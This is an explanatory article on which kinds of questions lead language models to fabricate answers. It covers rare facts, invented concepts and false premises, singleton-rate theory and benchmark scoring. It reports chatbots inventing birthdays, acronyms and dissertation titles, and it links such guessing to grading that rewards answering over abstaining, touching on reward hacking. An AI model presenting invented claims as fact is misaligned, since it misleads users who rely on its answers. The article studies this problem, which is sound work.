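# Question types that lead language models to fabricate answers, and how users learn to anticipate them

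## What counts as a hallucination and when a question type is prone to one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions by generating text one small piece at a time. Much of what they write about the world is correct, but they sometimes make up a birthday, a court case or a journal article and present it just as fluently. Researchers call such an invention a hallucination. Some questions lead to hallucinations more often than others. A model that always gets the capital of France right may give a false birthday for a little-known academic, and a different false one a minute later.

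### How a model answers from memory

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The trained model contains nothing like a table of facts. When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, the software picks one and adds it to the answer, and the step repeats until the answer is complete. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall this way, without web search or supplied documents.

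A model produces an answer in the same way whether or not its training text contained it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of a research paper for general readers, points out that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. A person's birthday follows no pattern, but a model learns the form of a birthday well, a day and a month, and can fill it in for anyone.

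In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking language models for facts about Kalai, the first author. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. When asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles that were plausible for a computer scientist but wrong.

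The fluency and precision of an answer give a reader little help in judging whether it is true. A model can write false answers as fluently as true ones because both rely on the same language patterns, which it has learned thoroughly. An exact date from a person usually suggests that they looked it up, but a model can produce an exact date as easily as a vague one. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn".

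### Hallucination and four neighbouring failures

A hallucination is a fluent statement that a model presents as fact although neither what it learned in training nor the material it was given supports the statement. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a thing or a detail, such as a court case, a date or a software package. An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer, says it does not know, or says the thing asked about does not seem to exist.

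Many false answers are not hallucinations in this sense. If the training text repeats a popular error often enough, a model that repeats the error is reproducing what it learned. TruthfulQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) from 2022, tests for popular errors of this kind. Developers have often used it to measure hallucination, but Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that it instead measures whether a model has absorbed human falsehoods.

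Outdated knowledge is a similar case. Bang and colleagues give the example of questions about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training text ends before the most recent Games will name the previous ones, and that answer is consistent with its training text.

In a reasoning error, the model has the information it needs but uses it incorrectly. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives 1+1=3 as an example of an error that researchers should distinguish from hallucination.

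Chatbots also give false answers when they accurately repeat something a person made up. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, posted on his blog a ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place, and based it on a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, according to Futurism, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes chatbots passing on claims about an illness that researchers had made up.

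Fabrications, outdated facts and popular misconceptions are equally false to the person who receives the answer, but they have different remedies and probably turn up on different questions. Abstaining when unsure would reduce fabrication, but it wouldn't help a model that confidently gives last year's facts, which needs newer documents. Popular misconceptions cluster around subjects that people write about a great deal, whereas a model is most likely to fabricate on subjects that appear rarely or never in its training data.

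### Where authors disagree about the line

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers studying automatic summaries then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As chatbots began answering questions without a source document, many authors used it for any fluent factual error.

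Liu and colleagues illustrate the resulting confusion with an example. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarization might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a specialist in question answering might not, because it is true.

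Current authors disagree on what counts as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues define hallucination by groundedness, meaning whether the training data or the supplied text supports the statement. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, though they mention groundedness as a common alternative. Others use broader definitions. Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes logical inconsistencies and confusion about time, and the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) has a category for logical fallacies.

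The choice of definition changes which real outputs count as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the user's prompt, but under Fan and colleagues' definition it looks more like faulty reasoning. The definition also matters when a model with no information about a birthday guesses the right date. Nothing supported the answer, but anyone who tests for truth will mark it correct.

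The choice of definition also settles much of the dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio reports that an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proves that every computable language model must hallucinate on some questions. The proof counts any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know" unless that is the correct output. OpenAI holds that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Both claims can be true, since OpenAI does not count abstaining as hallucinating.

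Groundedness is the better definition for identifying which questions lead models to invent answers, because it picks out cases where the model had no basis for its answer. But it is hard to apply, since outsiders rarely see the training data. Bang and colleagues address this by writing questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that most advanced models were trained on them. Fan and colleagues reply that a model may have learned something different from another source, so a conflict with Wikipedia does not prove a conflict with the training data. They make the model cite a source for each factual claim and then check the source. Most other benchmarks compare the answer with a reference answer, so published hallucination rates usually include some outdated facts and reasoning errors as well as inventions.

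### When a question type is prone

A question type is prone to fabrication for a given model when the model is much more likely to fabricate an answer to a question of that type than to questions on average. There is no agreed threshold for "much more likely", and the average depends on the mix of questions that a tester or user asks.

Two things have to happen before a model fabricates. It must lack the answer, and it must fail to abstain. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the probability is a product:

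P(fabrication | type) ≈ P(lacks the answer | type) × P(answers anyway | lacks the answer, type)

A hypothetical example shows why both factors matter. Suppose a model lacks the answer to half of all questions about minor medieval battles but answers only a tenth of those anyway. It then fabricates on 5% of all questions about the battles. Suppose it lacks the answer to only a fifth of questions about the page numbers of well-known books but answers nine-tenths of those anyway. It then fabricates on 18% of the page-number questions. The battles are safer to ask about, even though the model knows less about them. When a question is about something that does not exist, nobody has the answer, so the fabrication rate depends only on how often the model abstains.

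A model that fails to answer a question may still have the answer stored in its parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded, or stored in the model's parameters, if the model could supply it when given the text before it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them asked in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk club, instead of where Oasis first played). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% without "thinking", the intermediate text that many models now write before answering.

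That second figure partly reflects a strict test, since a fact failed if the model missed any one of four questions about it. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, so the share of stored facts may well be lower for material from obscure documents. Still, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model never learned the right one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) supports this with its finding that correct answers often sit among a model's improbable outputs, and that training which rewards the model's own rare correct attempts makes it recall them reliably. The distinction matters little to a user asking a question, because the model can't give a stored answer that it can't recall.

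Researchers have partly traced why models fail to abstain. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of that period, that is active by default and leads the model to say it has too little information. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses the circuit and the model answers. For an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" signal, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same misfire can occur naturally when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, so half-familiar names may be riskier than wholly unfamiliar ones. However, the finding comes from one model, and Anthropic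 says its method captures only a fraction of the computation.

Training can have the same effect. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only help the score. A guessed birthday, for example, has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for such tests teach their models to guess. Liu and colleagues would attribute a confident guess of this kind to bad incentives and reserve "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world. They also warn that abstention is a limited cure, since a model that admits it cannot find the "Submit" button on a web page still has not submitted the form.

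Whether a model abstains at the right moments depends on its calibration, which is how closely its stated or internal confidence matches how often it is right.

### Wrong out of how many?

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, and it answers 60 correctly, answers 30 wrongly and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 30% if the tester divides the wrong answers by all 100 questions, 33% if by the 90 it attempted, and 75% if by the 40 it did not answer correctly.

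All of these are in use. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, divide by the questions not answered correctly, a group in which they include partly correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, keeps that formula. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions, and *KGHaluBench* (2026) uses the same denominator for one of its two rates. OpenAI's summary divides by all questions. Its figures for two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, allow a comparison on all three:

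| Wrong answers as a share of | Invented example | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30% | 26% | 75% |
| questions not answered correctly | 75% | 33% | 99% |
| questions attempted | 33% | 54% | 76% |

The two OpenAI models had nearly the same accuracy, 22% and 24%, but the first abstained on 52% of the questions and the second on 1%. The ranking of the invented model and gpt-5-thinking-mini depends on the row. The invented model answers far more questions correctly, so its answers deserve more trust, but when it doesn't have the correct answer, it guesses instead of abstaining more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini does.

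A rate based only on the questions a model fails to answer correctly describes its behaviour when it lacks the answer, and this rate can rise while the model becomes more useful. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 1 abstention scores 90% (9 of 10) on this measure, worse than the 75% in the invented example, although it gives wrong answers less than a third as often. Long answers need another denominator, and Fan and colleagues use the number of claims they could extract and verify, so a reply with two invented claims out of twenty scores 10%.

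The DeepLearning.AI news item *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* wrongly defines the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which cannot both be shares of the same total. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained the rate correctly in December 2025, warning readers that a 91% rate for Gemini 3 Flash did not mean that 91% of its answers were false.

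Such misreadings can shape a user's mental model, the informal beliefs about a system's strengths and weaknesses that the user relies on to predict its next answer. Someone who reads the 88% as a share of all answers will expect Gemini 3 Pro Preview to be wrong nearly every time, even though it answered more than half of a deliberately hard set of questions correctly.

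## Questions about rarely recorded facts

The birthdays of private people, the lives of minor figures, local history and the details of small venues are risky subjects because few texts record these facts and a model can't work them out from what else it has learned. Text about thousands of village halls may teach a model that a hall probably has a kitchen, but not when a particular hall opened or who paid for its roof. Facts like these make up the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in training text.

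The names of small organisations cause the same trouble. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots abstained. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

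### Facts that follow no pattern

That article, published in *Nature*, revises the 2025 paper in which Kalai and colleagues reported DeepSeek's invented birthdays. In both versions, they argue that a base model, which has only been through pretraining, will get some facts wrong even if every statement in its training text is true. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the result, which did not cover questions or abstentions, in the 2024 paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

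The argument starts with a simplified kind of fact that Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary. Each question has a set of possible answers, and chance alone determines the single correct one, independently for each question. The training text contains either the correct answer or "I don't know". Birthdays come close to this, since there are 365 possible dates and knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's.

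Most real facts are only partly predictable. A surname may be a clue to a country of birth, and a chapel's region may be a clue to the century it dates from. Such clues narrow the possible answers without settling on one, so they mainly make a wrong answer more believable. Minor biographies mix predictable facts with unpredictable ones. A model can safely infer that a chemistry professor studied chemistry, but not where or in which year.

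### From judging answers to writing them

The next step compares writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Kalai and colleagues call the judging task the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of its statements are true and appear in proportion to their frequency in the training text, and the other half are false and picked at random.

Any language model can serve as the judge. It assigns a probability to every statement, so a tester can count a statement as "valid" whenever its probability exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

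error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration at that one cut-off as the gap between how often the model's output falls above the cut-off and how often real text does.

The proof covers the two ways the judge can err. The judge may accept a false statement because the model gave it a probability above 1/E. The false half of the judging test is spread evenly over E statements, so each makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. The model therefore writes the accepted false statement at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

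The judge may also reject a true statement because the model gave it a probability below the cut-off. A calibrated model produces statements below the cut-off about as often as they occur in real text. At most V of these statements are true, and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so true statements can't make up much of this output and the rest must be false.

A base model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice the error rate of a classifier that labels answers as correct or incorrect. Both rates are low for spelling, because it follows rules that can be learned. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the classifier can only guess whether a given date is right, so it is wrong about half the time. Doubling that rate gives about 100%, so a base model that names a date for such a person will almost always be wrong.

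Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the probabilities above the cut-off were too high or too low as a group, scaling them down or up would improve the model's predictions, so training would make that change. The theorem implies errors only for models that imitate their training text well. A model that answered from a fixed database and said "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, but its output would no longer resemble its training text, and δ would be large.

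### The singleton rate

To estimate how many facts a base model will get wrong, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher sees 100 birds in a day, including 20 species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet seen that day is about 20%.

The singleton rate applies this to facts. It is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. For arbitrary facts, and with a probability of at least 99%, every training method produces a model with

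error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, and ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The term with √N accounts for chance variation in the sample. The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each answer can be worded only one way, and that testers ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail.

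If a model's training data contains 100 million statements about people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of a particular person's birthday, the singleton rate is 0.20. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so 2/E is 0.0055. The sampling term is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or 0.0146. If δ is 0.01, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0.01, or about 17%.

The bound weakens quickly as the sample shrinks. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, it falls to about 7%. With ten thousand statements, the sampling term alone exceeds 0.9 and the bound is useless. It is also useless for questions with only two possible wrong answers, because 2/E is then 1.

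Kalai and colleagues also prove a limit from the other side. Some calibrated model achieves an error rate no higher than

singleton rate − singleton rate/(E + 1) + 13/√N

where E is this time the largest number of wrong answers that any question allows. In the example with 100 million statements this comes to just over 20%, so the singleton rate is close to the best that a calibrated base model can do.

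In the proof, the best model memorises every birthday that appears even once, including the 20 million single-mention ones, and is wrong only about people whose birthdays never appear. The number of single-mention birthdays only indicates how many such people remain. Real models make further errors because they also fail to learn or recall some facts in their training data.

The error rate also depends on what people ask. Most statements about birthdays in training text concern well-known people, so a user who asks mainly about private individuals is mostly asking for birthdays that are missing from it. By contrast, training text repeats the capitals of countries so often that their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

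According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by other researchers largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. Kalai and colleagues name references as an exception. Authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and preprint servers, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet models have often invented them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The singleton rate is a lower bound on the error rate, and other causes can push errors well above it.

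### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. This could teach the model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this.

Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining.

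A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some threshold t between 0 and 1, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
= [p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t]/(1 − t)
= (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from guessing is positive only when the model's confidence p exceeds the threshold t, so the model should guess only then. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 to 3 points and 0.9 to 9 points. (The 2025 version misprints the second penalty as 2.) A model that is 60% sure of a date should answer at a threshold of 0.5, where it gains 0.2 points on average, and abstain at 0.75, where answering loses 0.6 on average. A blind guess at a birthday loses 0.99 points on average even at a threshold of 0.5.

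Few tests score a wrong answer lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 and a passable answer containing hallucinations may score 5 or 6.

They also measured what a developer would lose by reducing hallucination. In February 2026 they ran four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and added a check. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives right and wrong answers as shares of all questions. The wrong share is each model's accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

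| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out.

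Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. When they did this, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every time.

### Objections to this account

*Nature*'s readers and earlier ones have had several grounds for doubt.

 

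*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account altogether. It argues that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, must always produce a next piece of text, so it has no mechanism for withholding an answer and rewards cannot teach it to do so. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "I don't know" is also a piece of text and training can make it more or less probable.

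Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions when given no grading instructions, and on 1.5% when the instructions gave no credit for abstaining. Correct answers rose from 16% to 22% of all questions, while wrong answers rose from 21% to 77%.

Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes, but they analyse the training objective and do not separate the two by experiment. The grading argument alone shows that guessing is rewarded, but not how much of a model's guessing comes from that reward. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate the causes by comparing obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model has about equally little information in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

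Better rewards also help only if a model can tell when it lacks an answer. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OLMo 2, a family of models whose complete training text is public, by asking the models to judge their own answers to multiple-choice questions. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correctly judged 80–84% of its answers when the questions came from its training text. When the questions were about events after its training, it correctly judged only 53–55%, little better than chance. If leading models have a milder form of the same weakness, it would help explain their negative scores under heavy penalties.

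Other work questions how much of the problem comes from missing knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled one of them out. One question describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as choices. A model may still pick Einstein because training text links him to relativity so often. Eight model configurations chose wrongly on 2.5% to 37.2% of the 2,925 questions, often despite answering correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone.

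The description in these questions contains the clue that settles the answer, so many of the failures are closer to reasoning errors than to invented facts. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) is more relevant. It examined hallucinations from instruction-tuned models and found that in 16–47% of them, the model had still assigned substantial probability to the correct answer. This share grew with model size. At least half of the hallucinations showed no such sign that the model had stored the answer. The singleton argument concerns facts missing from the training data, and it is compatible with a second group of errors on facts that the model has stored.

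*Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala's original framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues respond to a similar concern in the 2025 paper by assuming that the training text is entirely true. A false statement then cannot be grounded in it, and their bound holds under either definition of hallucination.

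### Whether accuracy still follows frequency

Two studies from 2023 showed that the language models of that time were less accurate on rarely recorded facts. Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question and found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and found that larger models improved mainly on the popular subjects.

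Models from 2024 still showed the effect. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) checked the claims in biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B, grouped by how often each person's name occurs in text. The claims were correct substantially less often for people mentioned rarely or very rarely than for those mentioned frequently.

How often a fact appears in training text affects whether a model knows it, but models of similar age differ greatly in whether they decline or guess when they don't know. Bang and colleagues drew equal numbers of questions from ten groups of Wikipedia pages, sorted by how central each page is in the network of links, as a stand-in for its frequency in training text. GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions and was wrong on 45% of those it attempted. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and was wrong on 27% of its attempts. GPT-4o therefore answered about 43% of all questions incorrectly, compared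 with about 12% for Llama, although it also gave far more correct answers.

Developers of the leading models rarely disclose their training text, but OLMo 2's is public, which allows a more direct test. Ye and colleagues searched it for names that occur exactly once. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity scored 84% on rare facts about these names, while the model's own answers scored only 54%. The gap narrowed in larger models. A single mention can therefore leave information in the model that its answers don't reflect, much as Calderon and colleagues found for Wikipedia facts.

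Accuracy on facts missing from the training text stayed below 50% even in the largest model. On questions from web pages in the training text, accuracy rose from 70% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 80% in the 32-billion-parameter model. On events that happened after the models were trained, it rose from 33% to 44%. Ye and colleagues had removed every current-events question that any of the models could answer without multiple-choice options, so this comparison exaggerates the gap. Some correct answers to the remaining questions must also have been lucky guesses.

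The best evidence on current models comes from *Blind Men and the Elephant* by Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026). They collected web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text and looked for facts on which two pages disagree. This gave them 1,094 questions with two documented answers each, which they put to 32 models without web search. A model failed a question if it gave neither answer or added an incorrect one, so abstentions counted as failures.

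In the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell sharply with model size, from 81% of questions at 2 billion parameters to 42% at 9 billion, 25% at 27 billion and 8.5% at 397 billion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 failed on only 2–3%. Frequency also mattered. Across the models, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of pages supporting the more common answer was associated with a failure rate about 10 percentage points lower. This is only an association, because Pan and colleagues counted pages in a public collection, not in each model's own training text.

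These low failure rates don't extend to the rarest facts. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported both answers, so every fact was mentioned in several places. They also counted either answer as correct. On SimpleQA, where only one answer is correct, GPT-5 was wrong on 44% of all questions.

The largest models can usually recall a fact that several web pages repeat, which small models often could not. They may still fail to recall a fact mentioned only once, and they cannot recall one that their training text never contained. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, similarly finds that scaling has improved average performance but that failures on low-frequency knowledge persist. Because rare facts are hard to collect in large numbers, *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) proposes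 testing models on invented concepts instead.

### Obscure people and obscure details about famous ones

A fact can be rare in training text even when its subject is popular. The text mentions Einstein constantly and repeats his birthday many times, but it may name his dentist once or never. Studies that rank questions by the popularity of their subject can miss this rarity. The relevant measure is how often the text connects the subject with the answer.

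*LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from their training text, measures how often a fact appears in that text by counting passages that mention both the subject and the answer. This count did not fully determine which facts a model learned and which it forgot. The paper suggests that when a fact first appears in training and how the text names the subject may also matter.

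SimpleQA includes a question about a rare detail of a famous person's life, the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Santa Anna is well known as a president of Mexico, so a model will have plenty of material about him, but it may still lack these dates.

Questions about rarely recorded details of famous people may carry an extra risk, because familiar names make Claude 3.5 Haiku less likely to decline to answer. If the same is true of other models, a model that lacks a detail about someone will be less likely to decline when that person is famous. Questions about obscure people are still riskier overall, because the model will lack almost every detail about them.

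Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that models can struggle with a detail even when its subject is easy to identify. One question was about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The researchers asked each question in two forms, one with the subject's name and one with a description, such as the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity. Across eight leading models, the share of questions that received both documented answers differed by less than one percentage point between the two forms.

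The subject area made a much larger difference. Averaged over all 32 models, including the small ones, the share of questions with both answers was 39% for people, organisations and events, 12% for government and civic affairs, and 6% for consumer products and services. The models failed outright on about 32% of questions in each of the last two areas. Pan and colleagues suggest that developers often repeat Wikipedia in training text, which favours prominent people and events, while product prices, vote counts and exact dates appear less often.

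## Questions about things that do not exist and questions with false premises

A false premise is an untrue assumption in a question. "When was the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival founded?" has one, because a computer program made up the festival. Most models are more likely to fabricate an answer to that question than to "Does the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival exist?", which has no false premise. A model can safely answer either question by saying that it knows of no such festival.

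### Invented terms and names

Jung and Gonen measured this difference with PHANTOMBENCH, a benchmark of 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms, mostly medical, and 25,510 are names of events, conferences, creative works and places.

A program made most of the terms by replacing half the words of a real term. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", and turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It made names by joining a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Wagner".

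To remove combinations that were real, Jung and Gonen searched for 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared there. They also removed some names so that no single pattern appeared too often. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web for 2,260 of the remaining concepts. It flagged 4.6% as existing, and leaving those out barely changed the results. Two people rated a sample and found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but the invented names less specific than real names.

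The main test used four kinds of question, asking whether each concept exists, what it means, when it arose or took place, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply abstained. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, questioned the premise, asked for context or offered a similar real term. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that did not abstain. On a sample of 120 replies, the judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

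Six widely used open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, were tested on the whole benchmark, and another 17 models were tested on parts of it. The figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of the 23, come from questions about 1,060 terms and 1,200 names.

| Hallucination rate (share of all replies) | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six open models | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |
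| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, terms | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, names | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

Without Gemma 3 12B, the six-model average falls considerably, to 10% for questions about existence and 23% for questions about meaning. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception to the pattern, since it almost never made up a date but treated one in ten invented concepts as real when asked directly. It also tended to abstain on common real concepts, so some of its caution is indiscriminate. Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated more often than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash on seven of the eight measures.

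Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning have the highest average rate because an open-ended question allows more plausible answers than a request for a date. They also found that models did worse on questions about a term's etymology, uses and related concepts than on questions about dates and places.

The names probably contribute too. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", suggests a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. A model that gives this meaning without a caveat counts as hallucinating, though the inference is reasonable. A model can also guess the location of the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival from its name. Neither name suggests a date, so the figures for dates are probably the cleanest measure of invention.

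An abstention can also contain a fabrication. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 11 included false information about something related. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, Mistral 7B replied that the crash was not widely known, then described a shuttle train's collision at Los Angeles airport and gave an exact date.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

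Larger models recall more rare facts, as Pan and colleagues found, but they are not reliably better at rejecting invented ones. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate on questions about the meanings of invented terms fell from 23% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. On questions about the locations of invented events and other named things, it fell from 33% to 16%, then rose to 43%. Llama 3.3 70B gave meanings for 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B, although the two models differ in version as well as size.

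Jung and Gonen report higher hallucination rates for reasoning models, which generate reasoning before they answer, than for other models. At its low reasoning setting, one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, treated only 4% of invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but it gave meanings for 55% of the invented terms. At the medium setting, it gave meanings for 41%.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. Jung and Gonen mostly compared reasoning models with unrelated models, so other differences could explain the gap. They also counted only replies that reached a final answer before the length limit. At the medium setting, GPT-OSS 20B finished 80% of its replies about the meanings of terms but only 25% of those about their origins. Fan and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing related models with and without reasoning. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly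 more with reasoning, especially on obscure real subjects, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

Training a model on medicine or law did not reliably help either. Averaged over the four question types, MedGemma 4B hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B did worse (76%) than the general Mistral 7B (67%). On invented legal terms, SaulLM 7B hallucinated on 90% of questions, compared with 64% for Mistral. Specialist training may teach a model how definitions in the field sound without teaching it which terms the field uses.

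### Invented things and obscure real ones

A user who asks about an unfamiliar painting may not know whether it is obscure or doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions on art, research, geography, history and science to test whether models treat the two cases differently.

Fan and colleagues compared real and invented items directly in their questions about art and research. Half of these questions were about real but obscure items, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and half were about invented artworks and papers. Both halves used the same templates, such as "Who created the artwork titled …?" and "What is the DOI of the paper titled …?" (a DOI is a publication's permanent identifier).

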